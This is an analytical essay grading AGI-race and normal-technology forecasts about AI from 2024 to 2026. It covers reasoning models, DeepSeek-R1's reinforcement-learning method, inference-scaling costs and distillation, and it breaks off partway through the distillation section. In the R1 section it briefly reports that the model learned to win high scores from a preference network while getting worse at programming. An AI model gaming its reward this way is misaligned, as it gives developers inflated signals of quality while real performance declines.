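# What AGI-race and normal-technology forecasters missed about AI, 2024–2026

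## What did the two camps predict, and what counts as a miss?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Two groups of forecasters stood out. Race forecasters expected that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at about human level, would arrive within a few years and that states, chiefly the United States and China, would compete to control it. Normal-technology forecasters expected AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, at a pace that depended on products, customers and institutions.

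Each camp has a main text from June 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. His book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), released on 4 June according to Lawfare, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Later that month, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI scaling myths* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

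Commentators have described several developments between 2024 and 2026 as surprises to both camps. Developers built models that reason at length before answering, and rivals copied the new abilities cheaply. Chinese companies took the lead in models that anyone can download. The US government repeatedly reversed its rules on selling AI chips to China, and Gulf states agreed to host American computing. Prices fell while total spending rose. Whether these were surprises depends on what the forecasters had written and when.

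### Some technical terms

The forecasts mostly concern large language models, which predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions are good. The pieces of text are called tokens and are often parts of words. The industry uses tokens to measure training data and set prices. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Aschenbrenner noted that OpenAI at first charged $30 per million tokens of input to GPT-4 and $60 per million tokens of output.

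Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used each time somebody runs it. People in the field compare these amounts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which came out four years earlier, an increase of three and a half to four orders of magnitude. Developers can also trade one kind of compute for the other. For example, a small model that trains for longer can match a larger one and cost less to run. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 20 times as much training compute as the original Llama of nearly the same size, according to the AI Snake Oil essay.

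A finished model is "just a large file of numbers on a server", as Aschenbrenner put it in the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*. A company can keep the file to itself and sell access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or publish it, as Meta did with Llama 3. A published model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, whether open or closed.

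Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text shrink very regularly as its size, training text and training compute grow together, a pattern known as scaling laws. Both camps accept these laws, and most of their dispute is about what follows from them.

### The race forecasters

Aschenbrenner argued that AI progress comes from larger training runs, better algorithms and what he called "unhobbling", which means helping a model use abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or letting it work in steps. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about as much again. Over four years, the two would combine to four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, before any gains from unhobbling. His headline figure for the four years to the end of 2027 was larger, about 100,000. Reaching it would require either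 a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he thought plausible but less than very likely, or faster algorithmic progress than his own best guess. He compared the last jump of this size, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He thought the next one could produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher.

He saw two serious limits, data and electricity. Developers had already used much of the internet's text, and he expected their models to plateau without a new method. He thought they would probably find one, since every leading laboratory was spending heavily on the problem. If his trend held, the largest training cluster of 2030 would draw about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production, and he argued that American natural gas could supply it. He worried less about money, because he expected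 each round of AI spending to earn enough to justify the next. He predicted that yearly world investment in AI would rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to about $500 billion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2028.

Aschenbrenner's predictions about governments rest on the argument that if models can do AI research, hundreds of millions of copies could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, and a lead of a few months might then decide a war. He thought no government that understood this would leave AGI to start-ups. In the chapter *The Project* he predicted that Washington would be slow and clumsy and then move all at once, as it did over covid in March 2020, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. It would treat AGI as "more like nukes than the internet". He expected that China, once it took the prospect of AGI seriously, would compete by building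 power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.

The AGI-race camp extends beyond Aschenbrenner, and its members' views vary. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario that puts dates on a race between American and Chinese projects to build AI far beyond human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author. His team includes Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who used to run a group advising policymakers on AI, according to co-author Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* in Astral Codex Ten. They wrote about the race largely as a danger, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win it. Parts of official Washington used similar language. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project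 for AGI". Commissioners could vote for that without agreeing with anyone's forecast of when AGI would arrive.

### The normal-technology forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in AI Snake Oil that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word. Users care whether a larger model gains new abilities, and no law governs that, even though it has happened often so far. Trends can also stop without warning. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s and airliner speeds in the 1970s, largely because manufacturers or their customers no longer found extra speed worth the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI developers might be near such a point. New text was getting more expensive to obtain, and many applications that existing models could already support had not been built or had not sold, partly because of running costs. Developers were therefore under pressure to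 make models smaller. They still expected training compute to grow for a while, since small models need more training to reach a given level of performance. On their view, business decisions and adoption would determine the pace of progress.

The two camps often interpreted the same facts differently. Both noticed that newer models did the same work for less money. Aschenbrenner counted this as algorithmic progress that would make the next models stronger, while Narayanan and Kapoor took it as a sign that the market wanted small models more than powerful ones. Both also discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players after training partly on games against itself. To Aschenbrenner, it suggested that letting models practise could get round the shortage of text. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this general line of thought by arguing that a board game is a closed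 world. They accepted that self-play might work for programming too, but expected such domains to be exceptions. Much of what happened after June 2024 depended on how many exceptions there were.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gave the camp its name ten months later. They class electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list these as methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a better model speeds up the first but may do little for the last, in which companies reorganise and laws change.

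By September 2025 they had renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* and published a guide explaining that the thesis predicts slow change even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. This was a shift of emphasis from their June 2024 essay, in which they wrote that the growth of language models might already be over. A sudden leap in ability therefore counts against the earlier essay but is little evidence against the later one. They also described the thesis as "a very weak claim" and declined to write dated scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would look much like 2025. This makes their predictions hard to prove wrong, but it also limits how much credit they can earn when events match them.

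The 2024 essay doesn't discuss rivalry between states. The camp relies on other people for that, above all the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge as an influence. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that the country that invents a technology may gain less from it than the country whose firms and schools adopt it widely. He sorted the measures in a standard index of national innovation into those for inventing technologies and those for spreading them. China's average world rank was 13.8 on the inventing measures, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 on the spreading measures, against America's 26.9. He concluded that judging China by its laboratories made it look much closer to technological leadership than it was.

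Ding limited his argument to long-run economic growth. He allowed that being first might matter more for military power, which is what Aschenbrenner was writing about. To some extent the two camps describe different contests, and each could be right about the one it describes.

In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a much-cited 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Chinese language models were years behind and relied on American research and chips, so fear of China was a poor reason to leave AI unregulated in the United States. They took no position on when AGI would come. They belong beside the normal-technology group almost solely because they expected no close race.

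The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus fits into the two camps even less neatly. Narayanan and Kapoor named him in 2024 among the researchers who had made the sceptical case, and in an interview with Communications of the ACM he traced his view to a 2022 essay on why scaling would not lead to AGI. But Marcus doubts the technology itself, while Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label of sceptic and think AI will matter about as much as electricity. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out", and he favoured systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. If language models had collapsed in 2025, Marcus would have been right, and the collapse would have counted against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

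### How to grade a forecast

Forecasters who mark their own work tend to give a single mark. Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*, judged all seven of his predictions from March 2024 correct, "with a possible asterisk" for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced that December. The asterisk is where the interesting question sits, and a score of seven out of seven hides it. A more useful test fixes the grades beforehand and goes by what the author wrote at the time. There are four:

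- Predicted: the author wrote that the development would happen, or probably would.
- Named as a possibility: the author described it without calling it likely.
- Judged unlikely: the author wrote that it would not happen, or probably would not.
- Not mentioned.

Each development gets separate grades for the event, its timing and its consequences, because forecasters are often right about one and wrong about another. An author misses a development by judging it unlikely, or by leaving it out when it mattered to the argument. Predicting something that doesn't happen on time is also a miss. Omissions count more in a long, wide-ranging text such as *Situational Awareness*, which covers chips, power, espionage and diplomacy in 165 pages, than in a short newsletter essay about scaling.

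Dates cause the most trouble in scoring these forecasts, because a text can only predict events that come after it. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, often cited as the classic statements of the two positions, came out within two weeks of each other in April 2025. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model the previous September. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published an open-weight one, and the US government had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips by country tier. Neither text should get credit or blame for these events, but both can be judged on later ones, such as the cancellation of that rule in May 2025. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 guide cannot be used to soften what they wrote in June 2024.

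Some forecasts have not come due. Aschenbrenner predicted a government project in 2027 or 2028. Philipp Dubach, a blogger who checked his record in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), found that by May 2026 the leading laboratories had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. That is evidence against the prediction, but its timing can't be graded until the predicted date.

Scenarios need different grading rules. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true but gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even when any one of them is improbable. In *AI 2027*, he and his co-authors aimed for the most plausible story they could tell at that level of detail. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, so the timeline is fair to grade as a prediction. An incident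 in the story counts only as a named possibility, unless they wrote elsewhere that they expected it.

A harder problem is that advocacy can change the outcome being forecast. Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim about the government project was "not normative, but descriptive". *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this and argues that his account helps to bring about the dangerous rivalry it describes. If so, a correct forecast would be weaker evidence that he understood what drives states, since he would have helped to drive them. A forecast can also fail because officials heeded it as a warning and prevented the outcome. No grading scheme fully removes this problem, but it helps to separate what an author expected from what the author urged. Aschenbrenner sometimes combines the two, as when he wrote that the power constraint "can, must, and will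 be solved", where only the "will" is graded.

GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, is a simple example of how the scoring works. In June 2024 the best score Aschenbrenner could report was about 60 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, while people with doctorates in the relevant field got about 80. He expected models to beat the test within "the next generation or two". By May 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3 per cent, and Dubach estimates that beating the test took roughly 18 months. Aschenbrenner therefore predicted both the event and its timing, although a "generation" of models has no fixed length and a looser reading could fit almost any date. The AI Snake Oil essay does not mention GPQA, so Narayanan and Kapoor get "not mentioned" for both.

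The predictions about consequences get a different grade. Models that could answer such questions existed by late 2024, but very few people used them at first. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day, according to the guide in AI as Normal Technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this sort of gap in general terms in 2024, when they accused Aschenbrenner of confusing benchmark scores with usefulness. Aschenbrenner had himself conceded in a footnote that companies might need a lot of tedious work to fit early models into their routines, and that revenue might lag as a result. The grade also depends on the date, because use of the thinking models rose sharply after August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that switches to them automatically.

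## Did anyone foresee models that reason at length before answering?

Aschenbrenner described models that reason at length before answering in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released the first one. Narayanan and Kapoor did not mention them that month, but by December they had explained well where the new models would and would not help.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often using thousands of tokens. Older chatbots could do a short version of this when users asked them to go step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, but they tended to go wrong after a few hundred tokens. Developers got past that limit with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

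### How training produces long reasoning

OpenAI said little about how it trained its reasoning models. At DeepSeek, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published their method in *DeepSeek-R1*. They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text, and used it to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model received 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic and wrote 16 answers to each, with the reasoning first and the final answer last.
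2. Software checked the final answers. A mathematical answer had to match the known result, and a program had to pass a set of tests. The software also rewarded the required layout, but it did not judge the reasoning itself.
3. For each answer, the software calculated an "advantage": the answer's reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
4. It then adjusted the model's parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage became more likely and those in the other answers less likely. It limited the size of each change and penalised drift from a recent copy of the model.

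Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right and earn one point each, while the rest earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that the model can solve some of the time. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

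Long answers did well, even though the software gave no reward for length. A model that checks its work or drops a failing approach reaches the right result more often, and training then reinforces the whole answer, including the checking. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

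R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples. It then used reinforcement learning, trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, about the same as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, excluding the cost of making the base model and assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller models.

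The method depends on a reliable way to check answers, which doesn't exist for writing. For such tasks, DeepSeek used a second neural network to predict which answers people would prefer. If training continued for too long, R1 learned to get high scores from this network while it got worse at programming, so DeepSeek used preference scores only in the last 400 steps. Guo and colleagues called it an open challenge to scale up reinforcement learning on tasks that nobody can check reliably.

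### Why each gain costs more than the last

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with two charts of its AIME accuracy, one against training compute and the other against inference compute. In both, accuracy rises in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the one before.

The scores in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) show the same pattern. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model until then, solved 12 per cent of the AIME problems on average. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74 per cent. It reached 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000. Multiplying the number of attempts by 64 added nine points, and multiplying it again by about 16, while also changing how the answer was chosen, added ten.

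A simple model of repeated attempts gives a curve of this shape. If a model solves a problem once in ten tries on average, ten attempts give it about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. A problem it solves once in a hundred tries needs about a hundred attempts for a similar chance, and a one-in-a-thousand problem needs about a thousand. If a test has similar numbers of problems at each of these levels, each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly the same number of solved problems. Plotted with attempts on a logarithmic scale, the score then rises in a straight line until it nears 100 per cent and flattens. A reasoning model needs fewer attempts because it can learn from a failed approach before trying another, but it still uses many times more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones.

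In December 2024 OpenAI previewed a stronger model, o3, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy and that earlier language models almost always failed. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7 per cent with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5 per cent with 1,024, using 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize now estimates that the smaller run cost $26 a puzzle and the larger $4,560. It had paid people about $5 for each puzzle they worked on. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize could not tell how much that had helped.

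In both runs, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer reasoning.

### Aschenbrenner's "test-time compute overhang"

Aschenbrenner observed that people do most useful intellectual work over hours, weeks or months. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. He thought that GPT-4 had most of the ability it needed for longer work and lacked only a few skills, such as planning and noticing its own mistakes. He called this unused potential a "test-time compute overhang".

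He suggested that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach a model to correct itself, and imagined it writing "hm, that doesn't look right, let me double check that". R1-Zero developed very similar habits seven months later. Guo and colleagues agreed with him about the cause. They concluded that base models already had substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute would bring it out.

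To convert tokens into working time, he assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. The last column of this table adds what OpenAI and DeepSeek had reached by January 2025.

| Tokens per task | Human equivalent, according to Aschenbrenner | Increase over ChatGPT in June 2024 | Early example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None | ChatGPT |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times | o1, about 2,000 in OpenAI's chart |
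| Tens of thousands | Half a working day | 100 times | R1, which could write up to 32,768 in tests |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 1,000 times | o3, about 335,000 over 6 attempts |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times | o3, about 57 million over 1,024 attempts |

Going from hundreds of tokens to millions is an increase of four orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner estimated the effect of such an increase using *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game through self-play, to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks chose moves with the help of a search through possible continuations, and a longer search used more inference compute. Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much inference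 compute at the same playing strength.

Fifteen is about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so increasing inference compute by 1.2 orders of magnitude is equivalent to increasing training compute by 1. Increasing inference compute by 4 orders of magnitude is then equivalent to increasing training compute by about 3.3, a factor of roughly 2,000. Aschenbrenner rounded this down to 3 and compared it, very roughly, to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If developers could get a model to think productively for months, they might gain as much as they had from a generation of larger training runs.

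Aschenbrenner introduced the calculation with "if a similar relationship held", and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Jones measured the exchange rate on a single size of Hex board, nine by nine, and varied the search from 1 position to 512, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner's calculation used 4 orders of magnitude, which is well outside that range. Even within the range, the gains from a longer search levelled off for any given network. Hex also has fixed rules, so a program can work out exactly what position follows from each move and who has won. A language model planning a research project can only estimate the consequences of each step, and its mistakes can build up.

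Later work supports only part of the analogy. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites experiments by Neumann and Gros, who found that playing strength also rises with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Those results do not show that the exchange rate between training and inference compute applies to language. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, uses a less favourable rate in his post *How well does RL scale?*, where it takes 1,000 times the inference compute to match the effect of 100 times the training compute. At that rate, 4 orders of magnitude of inference compute are worth about 2.7 of training compute. Ord cites Jones and Epoch AI for this figure, although Jones's own rate implies only about 225 times the inference compute for the same effect.

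Aschenbrenner's conversion from tokens to human time is weaker still. By his measure, the 57 million tokens o3 used on each ARC-AGI puzzle in the larger run equal nearly five years of full-time work, but a person would solve one of these puzzles for $5. He had assumed each token would be as useful as a moment of human thought, and on these puzzles it was far less useful.

### What the sceptics expected

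Narayanan and Kapoor's June 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil came close to the subject when it discussed AlphaGo and its successors. They described self-play as a loop in which a slow, compute-intensive process produces good examples, a fast network learns from them, and the improved network then makes the slow process better. They expected the areas that gained much from self-play, possibly including programming, to be "the exception rather than the rule".

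R1's training isn't strictly self-play, since the model has no opponent, but it uses the same kind of loop and also needs a clear result. The essay was therefore right about the condition for success. It did not mention that a model might also improve by thinking for longer each time somebody used it.

In December 2024, when o1 was already available, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor accepted in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that inference scaling was real and expected rapid progress in the short term. They predicted large gains where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming, and small gains in writing or translation. They expected this difference because a model can't make up for missing knowledge by reasoning. For example, if it has never seen an idiom in a rare language, it can't work out the meaning by thinking longer.

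They were much less sure about the long run. They found the evidence for scaling "laws" of inference unconvincing, and wrote that "it remains to be seen" whether millions of tokens would help on any real-world problem. Part of their doubt came from their own research on models that keep trying until a checker accepts an answer. A slightly faulty checker will eventually accept a wrong one, and they found that in many realistic programming settings, results stopped improving after about ten attempts and then got worse.

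Marcus had made some of the same points in November. He called inference scaling expensive and unreliable, and guessed that it worked best in closed domains such as mathematics, where developers can create plenty of reliable training data. He noted that GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3 at almost everything, whereas o1 was "a far less uniform improvement".

The early gains from reasoning at length were uneven. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, OpenAI reported that in physics o1 scored 93 per cent to GPT-4o's 60, but in biology only 69 to 62. People who compared answers from an early version of o1 with GPT-4o's preferred o1's in mathematics and programming but not in some language tasks. ARC Prize found that o1's scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles were modest compared with its competition results.

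DeepSeek's tests of R1 at each stage of training are better evidence, because they isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In the round that concentrated on reasoning, the model's AIME score rose from 59 to 74 per cent, but its score on ArenaHard, which measures how well a model answers users' open-ended requests, fell from 77 to 73. The ArenaHard score reached 92 only after DeepSeek added general examples and training on human preferences.

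### Did millions of tokens help?

An early answer came from OpenAI's larger run of o3, which used about 57 million tokens per ARC-AGI puzzle and scored nearly 12 points higher than the smaller run. ARC Prize concluded that more compute improves results on unfamiliar tasks, at least up to that level. But Narayanan and his colleagues had asked about real-world problems rather than puzzles.

Programming contests show a similar gain. OpenAI gave o1 further training for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where each contestant could submit 50 programs per problem. OpenAI reported that the model scored 213 points under that limit. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it reportedly scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

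That result fits Narayanan and colleagues' explanation of when inference scaling works. With 10,000 submissions, the contest's official scoring picked out the best programs, so faulty checkers were not a problem. With only 50, OpenAI's own software had to choose among the candidates, and it could choose wrongly.

They had also warned in their essay that reasoning models performed poorly as agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps. On a test of reproducing the results of research papers, the best agent scored 38 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, and 24 per cent with o1-mini, a small reasoning model. Narayanan and colleagues suspected that developers had not yet trained reasoning models on tasks with feedback from tools, such as running code or searching the web. They thought this would be fairly easy to fix, and that fixing it might allow agents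 to build complex working apps from a single request. R1 could not use search engines or calculators, but Guo and colleagues also thought the necessary training would not be hard to set up, and they expected their next version to have it.

Developers have since run agents in large groups. In a later post, Ord described two "extremely capable" swarms from OpenAI, one with 1,200 agents. If each agent writes just a thousand tokens, a group of that size produces more than a million. On that evidence, the doubt about millions of tokens was mistaken, although many agents working at once are not the single, months-long train of thought that Aschenbrenner imagined. Aschenbrenner also assumed in his table that a model gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time, and Ord has asked whether that is true.

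Gains were uneven even within programming. On Codeforces, a contest site, R1 did better than 96 per cent of human competitors, compared with 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model built on the same base. On a test of fixing bugs in real software, R1 solved 49 per cent of the problems and V3 solved 42 per cent. Guo and colleagues explained that they had done little reinforcement learning on such problems because checking each answer takes a long time.

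Even so, "the exception rather than the rule" seems a poor guide to how much the gains matter, because the exceptions include much of mathematics and programming. If exceptions that large keep appearing, we will learn little about the economic effect from counting domains.

### The argument about cost

Ord's main objection is that people misread the charts. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he pointed out that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis means costs are growing exponentially. OpenAI's charts used this kind of axis, which made slowing returns look steady, whereas the logarithmic vertical axis on a chart of computer chips makes explosive progress look steady.

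Ord added that an exponential rise in compute is typical of brute force, which means trying repeatedly until something works. Other researchers had run ordinary language models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted it as solved if any answer was right. Their results also formed a nearly straight line between about 20 and 80 per cent of problems solved. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than this, but OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis, so they could not show it. He wanted to see a steeper line or a higher ceiling. In one comparison on AI research tasks, the human line was steeper than the models' lines, so people gained more from extra time.

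At the prices people were quoting in January 2025, o3's best run cost about $3,000 a puzzle, against $3 for an untrained person. Ord assumed in the essay that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold each year, and so forecast that a thousandfold reduction would take about five years. On this view, o3 was an early look at what would be affordable in 2030, and people could infer little about the speed of progress from the few months between o1 and o3.

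Costs on that test came down much sooner than he expected. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, published after the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, compared the new model with o3's run a year earlier and called the efficiency gains "stark". When o3's result came out, ARC Prize had told readers to expect costs to improve "quite dramatically" over the following months and years.

Ord made a broader argument in a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that doesn't depend on the price of one test. He estimated from OpenAI's published results that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the improvement that 100 times as much inference compute provides. Developers could afford such increases at first because they had started with very little reinforcement learning. Once they no longer can, he argued, most further gains will have to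 come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use of the model, whereas a training run costs the same however many people use the result.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts much of this but disputes that the burden will last. The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so a task that needs expensive reasoning this year may soon be cheap. Epoch AI also thinks there is too little data on scaling reinforcement learning to support Ord's ratio. Epoch AI and Ord could both be right about cost, since last year's abilities can become much cheaper while the newest ones stay expensive.

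Whether long reasoning is too expensive also depends on what it replaces. At GPT-4's original price, a million output tokens cost $60. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, that is about a month of human thought. If a model used its tokens half as well as a person uses time, its work would be extremely cheap. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, however, long reasoning cost nearly a thousand times as much as paying a person. A company might gladly pay for a month's worth of programming, but a $20 monthly subscription will not cover a thousandfold increase in the cost of each question.

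More thinking does not always help, either. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's released version of o3, which differed from the preview, sometimes used more tokens at its highest setting without doing better. ARC Prize notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that models' scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

### Grading the forecasts

Aschenbrenner's forecast of the event rates as "predicted". He expected developers to have agents that could work on a project alone for weeks by 2027, and he thought this would require longer reasoning. His forecast of the method rates only as "named as a possibility", because he introduced reinforcement learning with "perhaps". As a former OpenAI employee, he also had an advantage over most forecasters. He wrote that he had used only public information, his own ideas and general knowledge of the field, but he included San Francisco gossip in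 the list. According to ARC Prize, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also hinted in June 2023 that his company was working on something similar.

He gave no date for the first reasoning models, so he gets no credit for the three months. He forecast agents that work alone for weeks for 2027, so that prediction is not due yet.

His predictions about the effects of longer thinking have a mixed record. He expected it to bring "an insane jump in capability". The AIME and ARC-AGI scores show a very large jump on problems with checkable answers, but o1 brought no clear improvement in some language tasks. He also expected the same improvements to help produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, a date that has not yet passed. His estimate that four orders of magnitude more thinking would equal three orders of magnitude more training can't be checked, because nobody has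 measured this trade-off over that range in language models.

Narayanan and Kapoor are rated "not mentioned" for both the event and its timing. The omission matters because they asked in their June essay how far language models could improve, and reasoning turned out to be a large part of the answer. But the arrival of reasoning models does not refute their claim that scaling alone would not lead to AGI. ARC Prize said that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced o3's results, and Aschenbrenner too had expected progress to stall without a new method.

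On consequences, their December essay is rated "predicted" because it forecast uneven gains. The essay came out after o1, so the rating covers only later models such as R1. They posed their doubt about millions of tokens as a question, so it is rated "named as a possibility", though they plainly leaned towards no.

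## Why could new abilities be copied so cheaply?

A good base model can learn a new ability from another model's written answers, so a developer who comes second can skip much of the work. OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, but DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics scores four months later, in January 2025, and published its own method. That same month, a team mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington trained an ordinary model to reason at length in 26 minutes, using 1,000 examples. Aschenbrenner had expected secrecy to keep American laboratories years ahead, as long as they kept out spies.

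### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. There are four steps:

1. The developer collects questions, preferably hard ones from many fields.
2. The teacher answers them. A reasoning model also writes out its working.
3. The developer filters the answers, for example by throwing out those that are wrong or hard to read.
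4. The student goes through each remaining answer one token at a time and predicts the next token. Training adjusts its parameters so that the teacher's token becomes more likely.

The standard measure of error in the last step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the student assigned to the teacher's token. The error is 2.3 if that probability was 10 per cent and 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. Training lowers the average error across tokens.

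Distillation gives the student model far more guidance than reinforcement learning does. The student gets a correction at every token, even on problems it could not have solved alone. Under reinforcement learning, R1-Zero got only one score for an answer thousands of tokens long, and it learned nothing from a question when all its attempts failed.

### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the then-popular idea that free models trained on ChatGPT's answers would soon leave closed models with no advantage. They collected up to 150 million tokens of training data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. They used this data to train GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion.

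About 70 crowd workers compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70 per cent of the student models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger LLaMA's score fell from 20 per cent to 15 per cent after imitation training, compared with ChatGPT's 31 per cent.

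The student models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13 per cent of the time and the student model 81 per cent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors.

Copying a single skill went better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the factual test. After training on these, the larger LLaMA scored 27 per cent, closing 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. They concluded that a modest amount of imitation can't supply knowledge the base model lacks, and advised open-source developers to build better base models. They also wrote that one group could easily copy the behaviour of another group's model if their base models were equally good, and by 2025 many developers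 had good base models.

### Two experiments from January 2025

DeepSeek trained its student models on the same roughly 800,000 examples it had used in training R1. About 600,000 of them contained reasoning. To make those, DeepSeek had a partly trained R1 answer each question several times, then kept only the correct answers and removed any reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. At GPT-4's original price, that much text would have cost an outside buyer about $260,000, or more if the buyer had to discard many answers.

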